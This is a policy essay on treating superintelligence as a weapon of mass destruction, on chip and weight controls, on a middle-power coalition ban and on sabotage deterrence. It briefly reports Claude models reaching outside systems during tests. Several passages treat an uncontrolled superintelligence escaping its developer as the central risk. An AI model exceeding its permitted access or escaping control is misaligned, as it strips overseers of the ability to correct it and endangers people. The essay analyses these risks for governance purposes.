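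Critics can also object that superintelligence does not exist. This objection is legally weak, because the drafters of 1948 included a clause on future weapons. Governments have also banned weapons early before. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there, and in 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before any army was using them widely. But the objection is fairly strong politically. Few governments much wanted either of those weapons, while some of the richest companies in the world are trying to build superintelligence, which is also harder to describe in a ban.

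### Can a general-purpose system be a weapon?

The second premise is the hardest to defend, because companies build AI to write software, discover drugs and answer customers rather than to cause harm, which is what weapons are for. *The Path of Most Resistance*, an article from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises analyses that treat artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) as a nuclear-style "wonder weapon". It calls such AI a non-kinetic tool, meaning that it does no physical damage by itself. Such AI could cause strategic surprise, but only once an army had integrated it into its forces. The article accepts, however, that capable language models could spread recipes for weapons of mass destruction.

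Chemical weapons law deals with a similar difficulty. Chlorine killed soldiers in the First World War, but it also purifies drinking water, so a treaty could not sensibly ban it outright or ignore it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and held in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. *Chemical Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) summarises the idea by describing a chemical weapon as a chemical used intentionally to kill or harm through its toxic properties.

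Under this rule, police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In October 2025 Lithuania, speaking for dozens of states including the United States, told the First Committee that inspectors had three times confirmed tear gas in samples from the front in Ukraine. The states blamed Russia. UN Transcripts also records Ukraine's count of almost 11,000 cases since February 2023 in which Russian forces used munitions containing hazardous chemicals. Inspectors can evidently gather evidence of violations under a rule based on purpose, even where the rule doesn't prevent them.

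A rule that permits or forbids AI according to its purpose would be hard to enforce, because the same superintelligence could run hospitals and plan massacres on the same day. A chemical company that wants to attack a city has to divert its stock, put it into munitions and move it, and an inspector may notice. But a few lines of instructions could redirect an AI. Computing power is also a poor guide to purpose, since a developer looking for new medicines might need as much of it as one designing a weapon.

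The rule also misses the danger that most worries supporters of a ban, which is that people will lose control of a superintelligence and it will then kill them for reasons of its own. Its developer may have had only peaceful intentions, so a law based on the developer's purpose would have permitted the project until the disaster.

Supporters can reply that WMD law covers more than intentional use. In 1979, anthrax accidentally leaked from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet Union had already broken the Biological Weapons Convention by producing it for military use. Nuclear inspectors also count plutonium in civilian power programmes, even if its owners only want to make electricity. Governments could control the ingredients of superintelligence in the same way, whatever developers intend.

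That reply supports the claim that governments can regulate superintelligence as they regulate weapons, but it does little to show that superintelligence is a weapon. No country's law treats stored plutonium as a weapon, and governments inspect it because it could be made into one. A middle power would probably do better to propose classing superintelligence as a controlled material than adding it to the 1948 list of weapons of mass destruction.

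### Would states accept the controls?

The best evidence for the third premise is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which 193 states accept inspections, including of private factories. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is the best evidence against it, because it still has no inspectors even though biological weapons have been on the UN's list of weapons of mass destruction since 1948. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. In the 2025 debate, Nepal complained about the lack of inspections, and Iran accused the United States of blocking a solution for decades.

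States have accepted tight controls mostly on weapons they could do without. By the 1990s chemical weapons had little value to a modern army, which had better ways of killing people and could protect its soldiers against gas. Superintelligence, as long as nothing went wrong, would be the most valuable technology its owner had. Calling it a weapon of mass destruction might shift opinion in a parliament or lead an engineer to reconsider a job, but it would not make the technology less valuable to the American or Chinese government.

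### Four test cases

Suppose a model gives a terrorist group the help it needs to make a pathogen. Biological weapons have been on the list of WMDs since 1948, so the pathogen needs no new classification. The model is closer to a laboratory manual, or to an expert who answers anyone's questions. Governments can already punish the group, and they could require the developer to test for such abilities and block dangerous requests. Calling the model a WMD would also condemn its use by vaccine researchers.

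A group of agents that breaks into computer systems is further from the definition. Nobody died in the incidents of summer 2026, which included the break-in at Hugging Face and four cases reported by Anthropic in which its Claude models reached outside systems during tests. Agents that shut down a national electricity grid in midwinter might kill thousands, but governments have never classed ordinary cyberattacks as WMD, and if they did, several would have to include their own intelligence agencies' tools. Incident reporting and liability for damage fit this case much better than WMD status.

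An ASI that a company holds for economic use is the case that matters most to middle powers. A rule based on purpose would allow it, because its owner wants to make money by selling services, but the capability test in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would make it illegal from the day it existed. By comparison, Japan owns roughly 44 tonnes of plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. That is about 5,500 times the eight kilograms that inspectors treat as enough for one bomb, yet nobody says that Japan has weapons of mass destruction, because the material is for power stations and inspectors account for it.

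An ASI would be harder to tolerate than Japan's plutonium. Japan would need months to turn that plutonium into a usable arsenal, and inspectors would probably raise the alarm while other governments could still respond. The owner of an ASI might need no such conversion. It could also gain a decisive strategic advantage through wealth and research without attacking anyone. The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction does not cover that, so it is the wrong law for a government that mainly fears domination by a superpower.

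Once a developer publishes a downloadable model, thousands of people have copies, and a ban on possession would make universities and small companies holders of illegal weapons. Inspectors could not find every copy, so controls would be useful only before release. Today's downloadable models are not superintelligent, so the weapon-of-mass-destruction label would not apply to them, but a cautious drafter might set the threshold low enough to cover their successors. Countries that rely on free Chinese models would then be the first to lose them.

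### What the label would trigger

If the General Assembly declared superintelligence a weapon of mass destruction, the declaration would have almost no automatic effect. It would not give inspectors access to laboratories or require companies to stop work. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each cover only their own category, so superintelligence, as a fourth category, would have no treaty.

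Outer space is an exception, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit and doesn't define the term. Several companies are planning data centres in orbit. A government could cite the Assembly's declaration to argue that running a superintelligence in one would break the treaty, although the United States would surely dispute this. A 1971 treaty contains a similar ban for the seabed.

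Investors might also react. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has excluded companies that make components for nuclear weapons. It also owns shares in most large American technology companies, so Norwegian ministers would soon have to explain whether the new label applied to those companies.

Anything more would need new law. States could negotiate a treaty, which would bind only those that joined, or a government could apply the label domestically. In December 2025 President Trump declared illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction by executive order and told federal agencies to pursue traffickers with tools meant for WMD threats. The order needed no UN vote and did not bind other countries. A Canadian or Japanese law could likewise ban training superintelligence on national territory, but the immediate effect would be small because neither country has a developer close to building it.

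The third route is an order from the Security Council. Its model is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Under the resolution, every UN member must refrain from helping terrorists or other non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, ban them from obtaining such weapons by law, and secure, account for and control the export of the relevant materials. A committee collects national reports and arranges assistance, but it can't punish a government that does little to comply.

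The duties in Resolution 1540 cover only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although its preamble refers to all weapons of mass destruction. Classifying superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction would therefore not extend those duties to AI, and the Security Council would have to pass another resolution. The existing duties could still cover some models, because the duties on materials extend to technology that is on a state's own export-control list and could be used to make one of the three kinds of weapon. A government could put a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its list if the model had dangerous biological skills, and argue that existing law then required it to guard them.

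A version of Resolution 1540 for AI might order states to stop non-state actors from building superintelligence or stealing the weights of dangerous models. The United States and China might both accept this, since each fears terrorists with powerful AI, and it would bind everyone else too. But Resolution 1540 defines a "non-state actor" as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. If a new resolution used the same definition, OpenAI could avoid the ban by getting an American licence, and Alibaba by getting a Chinese one. Middle powers would take on new duties while the leading projects continued.

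Poorer states would also need help. In the 2025 debate, Thailand described its regional workshop on Resolution 1540 and its efforts to involve the whole of government. Nepal said the least developed countries lack the money and technical staff to enforce the disarmament agreements they have already joined. Tracking chips and model weights would add to that burden.

### Amodei's narrower proposal

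Dario Amodei of Anthropic, speaking by video at the Security Council's September meeting on AI, asked governments to start more modestly, with narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He named misuse by bioterrorists and loss of human control as the two main risks, and said both were serious enough for the Council and should not be left to economic and technology ministries.

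His example avoids the dispute about classification, because biological weapons are already WMD and AI is just a new way to make them. A ban alone would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention, with 189 parties by South Korea's count, already forbids states from making these weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 already requires national laws against private groups that try.

The proposal would be more useful if it put duties on developers. States could agree to make companies test models for biological skills before release, block dangerous requests and report attempts at misuse. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, so Amodei's company would have little extra work to do, while some of his competitors would have to catch up. That is a reason to read his proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal bad, since rules that leading developers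 can already follow are easier to pass.

President Trump announced an initiative in 2025 to use AI in support of the Biological Weapons Convention, and South Korea welcomed it in the First Committee that October. A middle power could attach duties for developers to that initiative. This would be more likely to survive an American review than a proposal with "superintelligence" in its title, but it would not address the loss of control.

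### Controls borrowed from WMD policy

Governments can also copy the controls on weapons of mass destruction without classifying superintelligence as one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats AI as a dual-use technology comparable to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and adapts three kinds of control to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. For the contest between the superpowers, it relies on deterrence through the threat of sabotage.

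The first control is to track advanced chips as governments track fissile material. Exporters would need licences, buyers would report resales, and officials would check that the chips were still where their owners claimed. Chips could have features that confirm their location or stop them working in unauthorised places. Middle powers would be essential because they make much of the chipmaking equipment and memory, and smugglers route chips through some of them.

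Chips are harder to guard than plutonium. Factories produce them by the million, they emit no radiation that inspectors could detect, and a developer with better algorithms needs fewer of them. Location checks also create a new dependence on the United States. If an American company can disable a chip that leaves its approved site, the US government could order the company to disable chips in Paris or Tokyo during a trade dispute. A middle power should want joint control over the ability to disable the chips before it installs them.

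The second control is to protect model weights as governments protect weapons designs. A thief can copy the weights of a very expensive model onto portable storage without altering the original, so the owner may not notice for months. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to defend against spies and disloyal employees as well as hackers. Most middle powers have no frontier weights of their own, but those that host foreign data centres would become responsible for guarding the weights stored there.

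The third control is safeguards inside the models and the services built on them. The paper compares these with the checks that companies making DNA to order use to refuse requests for known pathogens. Developers can train a model to refuse, filter what goes in and out, and reserve advanced biology for customers whose identity they have checked. The safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. They disappear when someone steals the weights or downloads a model and retrains it, so this control depends heavily on protecting the weights.

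These measures would reduce a danger that middle powers share with the United States and China, and middle powers could start on them without any agreement on whether AI is a weapon. The measures would not prevent either country from building superintelligence.

### The precedent of Iraq

A WMD label could make war easier to justify. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and UN inspectors returned. They had found no stockpiles by March 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded with help from Australia and Poland. The American and British governments relied on older resolutions to justify the invasion because they could not get a new one. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991.

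A false accusation about superintelligence would be even harder to disprove. Inspectors can look for nerve gas in a warehouse, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a superintelligence or recommending films. The target would probably be a middle power or a weaker state, because nobody would invade the United States or China over a suspicion. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has enormous data centres and no nuclear weapons. Some supporters of a ban accept force as a last resort. The draft agreement in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Summary* (2026) recognises a right to narrow attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

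Drafters can reduce the risk by stating explicitly that a resolution on superintelligence does not authorise enforcement action against anyone, and by leaving judgements about violations to independent inspectors. Before the vote on Resolution 1540, members worried that it might be used in the same way, and Britain told the Council that the resolution did not authorise such action. These measures would give only partial protection, since the countries that invaded Iraq in 2003 ignored the inspectors, but they would deny an attacker the claim that the UN had approved in advance.

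### A licence for two

The label could also make the superpowers' lead permanent. Critics make a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Cuba told the First Committee during the 2025 session that it did not want "another selective non-proliferation treaty", according to a United Nations transcript. Cuba was talking about material for nuclear weapons, but many governments would say the same about an AI treaty that exempted the United States and China.

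Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty answer that an unequal bargain was better than a world with 25 nuclear powers. This argument has some force for AI too, since two developers under heavy scrutiny may be safer than twenty that are rushing. But nuclear weapons mostly sit unused, whereas a superintelligence would be earning money and improving weapons every day, so countries that promised not to build one would fall further behind the longer they kept that promise.

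Controls can also disrupt ordinary trade. In the 2025 debate, Iran and Cuba complained that restrictions in the name of non-proliferation obstruct peaceful chemistry and biology. Both have obvious political reasons to complain, but a Brazilian hospital would have the same grievance if it couldn't buy chips because they might help train a banned model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a fairer model because it has no privileged members. Every party, including the largest holders, had to declare and destroy its stocks. Destruction was slow, and the United States missed its final deadline in 2012. It destroyed its last chemical weapon in July 2023, as Chaudhry and Klein note. But the United States had renounced chemical weapons before the treaty was finished because it no longer thought it needed them, and neither superpower has concluded that it doesn't need superintelligence.

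## A ban enforced by a coalition of middle powers

If the superpowers won't give up superintelligence by choice, other countries could try to deter them from building it. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori, Behrens and their two co-authors, who described the Vassal's Wager, propose doing this through an agreement. Its members would stop dangerous AI research at home and penalise anyone who continued it elsewhere, including the United States and China. Unlike most plans for a ban, this one would start without those two countries and try to bring them in later.

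### How the agreement would work

Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to every country outside the agreement, which would slow AI projects there. They would also limit imports of AI services from those countries, which would reduce the income that pays for the projects.

Amadori and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Since 2000 it has barred its members from trading certain industrial chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Anticipating this restriction, American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997, warning that they could otherwise lose $600 million a year in exports. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the companies were asking for something their government mostly wanted.

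The agreement would also define red lines in AI research and attach a penalty to each. A country that crossed the first would face tighter export controls. If it went further, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves by force.

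All members would impose each penalty together. The United States could easily punish the Netherlands for halting exports on its own, but it would have to spread its retaliation across dozens of countries if they all acted at once.

None of this would take effect until the members together had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of the world's population. A government could therefore sign early without losing much trade or provoking a superpower right away. Amadori and colleagues think the threshold is high enough to create real pressure but low enough to reach without either superpower. They expect membership to become more attractive as the group grows, because outsiders would lose access to a growing share of the world economy. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, leaving it to face everyone else alone.

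EU members would struggle to carry out their part. They control their own exports of sensitive goods, but the EU sets trade policy, and all 27 governments must agree to EU sanctions. One reluctant government could stop Germany and the Netherlands from imposing the later penalties. Members would also have to defend the restrictions under world trade rules, probably by invoking the exception for essential security interests. The import limits would also hurt their hospitals and businesses, many of which now depend on American models.

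### Which countries would have to join

The 20 countries that signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI are a reasonable stand-in for such a coalition, although none of them has agreed to a ban. The International Monetary Fund estimates their combined GDP in 2025 at about $18.1 trillion, or 15.5% of the world total of about $117 trillion. Germany alone accounts for more than a quarter of the group's GDP. The United Nations estimates their combined population at about 496 million, or 6% of the world's 8.23 billion people.

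They would need another $5.3 trillion of GDP, which Britain and France could supply between them. They would also need another 1.15 billion people, which is far harder:

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Does the agreement take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 signatories | 15.5% | 6.0% | No |
| Plus Britain, France and Japan | 25.4% | 9.2% | No |
| Plus Britain, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the EU | 33.7% | 12.4% | No |
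| Plus India | 19.0% | 23.8% | No, narrowly |
| Plus India and Japan | 22.6% | 25.3% | Yes |
| Plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh | 19.6% | 20.2% | No, narrowly |

Rich countries could assemble a third of the world economy and still fall well short on population. The simplest solution is to include India and one other large economy. Without India, the group would need all five of the next most populous countries outside the superpowers, plus another economy about the size of Belgium's. If the agreement measured GDP by purchasing power, which raises India's share, India alone would probably be enough. China could also make up the shortfall by joining, but other members might suspect it of using them against the United States.

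India did not sign the call. Given its old complaint about "nuclear apartheid", it might prefer a ban that applies equally to the United States and China. But it would give up cheap American and Chinese AI while its economy was still catching up.

The rule measures the size of the coalition, which is a poor guide to its leverage over AI. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together halt most advanced chipmaking, but they have only about 11% of world GDP and less than 4% of the world's people. Taiwan's membership would also be awkward, since most governments don't recognise it as a state. A coalition that included India and Japan but not the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan would meet both conditions but have much less to withhold. The drafters could fix this by adding a third condition, such as a minimum share of the production of chips and chipmaking equipment.

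### Limits on training, chips and research

The coalition would also need rules for its own members and a way to check compliance. Amadori and colleagues suggest combining their penalties with a separate verification system, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model. Training runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which inspectors would monitor. Larger runs would be illegal.

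Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 100 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms improve every year and get more out of the same computation. People could keep using existing models, but MIRI would also ban giving a model more than 10²³ operations of further training.

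Inspectors would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach the monitored threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the illegal one. A small hidden cluster could therefore do little, and larger ones are harder to hide. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would watch chip factories, and a member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site.

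The research restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce. They would cover work on training methods that greatly increase a model's abilities or reduce the computing power it needs, more efficient chips, and ways of spreading training across many sites. Without them, better algorithms would soon make the ceiling ineffective. But a new algorithm can start as one person's idea, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informants, which many universities would find intolerable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, leaks of sensitive information and new opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

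Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to lead. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and inspectors from both would have to approve each monitored training run. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps two years before someone else caught up. They therefore treat middle powers mainly as countries that might cheat, although those with particular leverage over AI development could join the Council later.

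A coalition that started without the superpowers would have to build its own inspectorate and do without American satellites and intelligence. It would have little to inspect at first, because its members train few models near the frontier. The best reason to start anyway is that the United States and China might find it easier to join a system that Canada, Japan and others had already tested on themselves.

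### When a pause serves a superpower's interest

Critics of a ban often argue that each superpower would cheat even if both preferred a world without superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with a model of two states that must each choose to race or pause. It has five variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | How far the leading state is ahead |
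| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | The cost of an uncontrolled ASI, where winning safely is worth 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about whether ASI is possible and who can build it |
| s | Safety, set at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races |

If the winner keeps control of its ASI, it receives 1 and the other state receives 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. A winner that raced has a 15% risk of losing control, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, because a pause is a delay to make the technology safe.

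If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's chances, and the size of this boost depends on B = (1 − s)/σ. The leader does better by pausing alongside its rival when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but its expected payoff is only about 0.69 − 0.12C because it may lose control. If C is below about 1.6, racing is better and a joint race is the only stable outcome. If C is above about 8.9, each state would pause even if its rival raced. Between those values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other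 to pause.

A pause is easier to sustain when winning the race would bring a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty also helps, because neither state can be confident that racing would bring victory. If one state has a large lead, it can safely pause, but the laggard may race because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues believe governments' estimates of C are rising. They point to polls, open letters, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which weakens this evidence. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model treats each country as a single rational player making one decision, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

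The model leaves out middle powers, but a coalition's penalty can be subtracted from the payoff for racing. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 would lower the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable from 1.6 to about 0.8. If a race had already begun and C were 2, the penalty would have to reach about 0.19 to make one state stop while the other continued. Penalties would therefore work much better before a race than during one. But even 0.1 is a tenth of the value of winning the contest for superintelligence, an enormous amount for trade restrictions to take away.

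*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more optimistic. It accepts the assumption behind the case for racing, that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage, but argues that such an advantage makes the race self-defeating. A rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. Any system that could defeat a superpower's army would be a disaster for its own developer if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy.

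They therefore think the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each would refrain if it expected the other to refrain. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing regardless of what the other did. In their example, both states receive 10 if they refrain and 1 if they race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table swaps the last two payoffs, but the text makes the intended values clear.) If a state thinks its rival will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Refraining is better once *p* exceeds one-ninth, so even poor verification would be enough.

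That result depends heavily on the payoffs. In the level contest from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state would need to be 79% confident in its rival if C were 2, but only about 20% if C were 5. Katzke and Futerman also assume that inspectors could tell an ASI project apart from ordinary AI. They think controls on AI in general would probably fail because civilian and military uses look too similar. If they are right about trust, middle powers would achieve more by providing neutral inspectors than by threatening embargoes.

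### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that even without a treaty, the superpowers may hold back from a bid for dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states threaten to strike a rival's project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

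Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM works, taking the United States as the leader. The estimate is the product of three probabilities. Delaney thinks it is 70% likely that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had ASI. Given that, he puts a 60% probability on China delaying American development by at least six months through sabotage, and another 60% on the United States then backing down instead of risking a world war.

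Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threatening to attack a rival's AI projects is neither credible nor safe. They doubt that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious moment to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, and a mistake could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. They expect superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so they recommend that the superpowers invest in protecting their own societies and promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

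Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone gives it a name, and that agreed escalation steps would make it less chaotic. They suggest a red line at AI systems conducting AI research without human involvement. They don't think the line has to be exact, since the United States deters attacks on its power grid without specifying exactly what would trigger retaliation. A country that ignored the threats would still have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow it down.

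This reply is more convincing for China than for Canada. Eleven of the 20 countries that signed the September call belong to NATO, and it is almost impossible to imagine them bombing their main ally. Hacking is more plausible, because a small country with skilled hackers could damage a training run and deny responsibility. But companies add computing power so quickly that even a successful attack on existing data centres might not delay them for long. Attacking chip factories would cause a longer delay, but many of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, which could stop deliveries instead.

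Middle powers that host American companies' data centres to gain influence over AI could also become targets for some of America's enemies. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, after which some banks reported outages and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that deterrence would be enough. It argues that some leaders may be so convinced they can win that no threat would stop them. The essay compares a ban to a wartime alliance, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union, in which rivals join forces to defeat a danger instead of deterring it. Churchill made that alliance after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, but governments would have to ban superintelligence before anything comparable had happened.

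### Does the UN Charter allow self-defence against AI research?

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* lists three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state defends itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. A coalition acting against a superpower would have neither its consent nor the Council's approval, since the superpower could veto it. The coalition could therefore use force lawfully only in self-defence.

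*Article XII* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* claims this right on the grounds that ASI could arrive so quickly, and do so much harm, that self-defence may require action in advance. Members would normally have to try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. Any attack would have to be proportionate and stop once the danger was over. The attacker would also have to explain publicly what it was targeting and why.

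This stretches the law a long way. Article 51 of the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack, often citing the American statesman Daniel Webster, who in the 1840s required a threat to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A company training a model months before anyone knows what it can do does not meet that standard. The project may also have no hostile purpose. If its developers lost control of it, the result could be worse than most wars, but it would begin as an accident.

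The closest precedent, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, is discouraging. Israel said it was preventing a future nuclear attack, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing as a clear violation of the UN Charter, even though the reactor's possible military use was much easier to explain than that of an unfinished AI model. Israel suffered few practical consequences, so a powerful state may be able to break the rule without much punishment, but a small coalition that bombed an American data centre should not expect the same treatment.

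*Article XII* has a better legal basis among its own members, who would agree in advance not to treat such actions as aggression. Members could argue that this amounts to consent, although lawyers would dispute whether a state can consent by treaty to a future attack. The argument would not apply to a superpower that had never joined. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that norms will change as governments recognise the danger, and argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, but for now this is a prediction about how the law might change.

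### Cost, defection and time

The most obvious objection to a coalition is that a superpower would accept the economic damage and keep going. If American leaders thought ASI was two years away and would settle every later dispute, they might accept a deep recession to get it. Amadori and colleagues largely agree, and they include self-defence in their proposal because even complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believes victory is close. They also argue that economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a more serious military deterrent. This answer is weak for countries that depend on the United States for much of their defence.

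The United States could also break up the coalition one member at a time. It might threaten Canada with tariffs, remind Estonia that it relies on American protection from Russia, and offer India cheap access to the best models. The offer to India would be especially dangerous because, if India left, a coalition of the 20 signatories, India and Japan would shrink from 25% of the world's people to less than 8%.

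Amadori and colleagues suggest heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties would keep some countries in but make others more hesitant to join. Ultimately, they rely on members' conviction. They think a government would be difficult to bribe if it expected superintelligence to end its independence even in the best case. They are probably right, but few governments expect that today, and an election can replace one that does.

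The third problem is time. Trade pressure works best early, when the evidence that might persuade governments to use it is weakest. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Amadori and colleagues do not expect the coalition to form quickly enough to avoid using penalties altogether. They think the delayed start could save time, because the first governments could sign now instead of waiting for everyone else.

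### The nuclear ban treaty

Middle powers have already written a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the great powers refused to give up. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and others spent several years building support for the ban. The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it. The treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

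More than 70 states have now joined the treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. The nuclear powers argue that the treaty does not bind them, and they continue to modernise their arsenals. Supporters can point to banks and pension funds that have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. This has slightly strained some companies' finances, but it has not removed any warheads.

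The nuclear ban treaty has no penalties for countries that stay outside it, whereas the AI coalition would restrict trade with them from the day it took effect. States with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally gave up little by joining the nuclear treaty. A superintelligence ban with trade penalties would be expensive for everyone, so it would probably attract fewer members and put more pressure on outsiders.

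The two groups also have opposite weaknesses. The nuclear ban's members, which include Indonesia, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Mexico, have about a fifth of the world's people but less than a tenth of its GDP. The signatories of the September call have a much larger combined GDP but far fewer people. Together, the two groups would come close to meeting both of the coalition's conditions. Only Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa belong to both, so their diplomats would be good people to ask for help in uniting them.

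The nuclear ban took more than four years to take effect after the Assembly's vote, even though it had determined sponsors and didn't need a new inspection system. An AI agreement with inspectors, penalties and a list of red lines would be much harder to negotiate.

### Campaigns in the British and Canadian parliaments

No government has adopted the coalition plan, so some of its supporters are trying to persuade legislators first. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London, wants an international ban on superintelligence. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote the coalition plan. In Britain, ControlAI's staff brief members of parliament and peers individually and ask them to sign a public statement. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

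The statement asks for less than the group does. It warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to introduce the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful systems. Politicians can sign it without endorsing embargoes or a ban, so the number of signatures overstates support for the coalition plan. The campaign still gives ministers reason to expect questions on a subject that few voters raise.

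ControlAI has taken the same approach in Canada, where it briefs legislators and argues that the country should help lead international action. Canada signed both the September call and the Paris declaration, so campaigners there can ask the government to go further rather than change its position. Canada depends on the American market, so it is unlikely to be the first country to impose trade penalties.

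Britain and Canada together have about 5% of world GDP but little more than 1% of the world's people, so winning over both parliaments would barely help meet the population condition. A British law could have a more direct effect, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and does frontier research there. Parliament could ban the development of superintelligence in Britain without waiting for other countries to act. Google could respond by moving the work to California, so the government would have to decide whether the ban was worth the risk of losing one of the country's most important technology employers.

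## Owning shares in AI companies and claiming part of their profits

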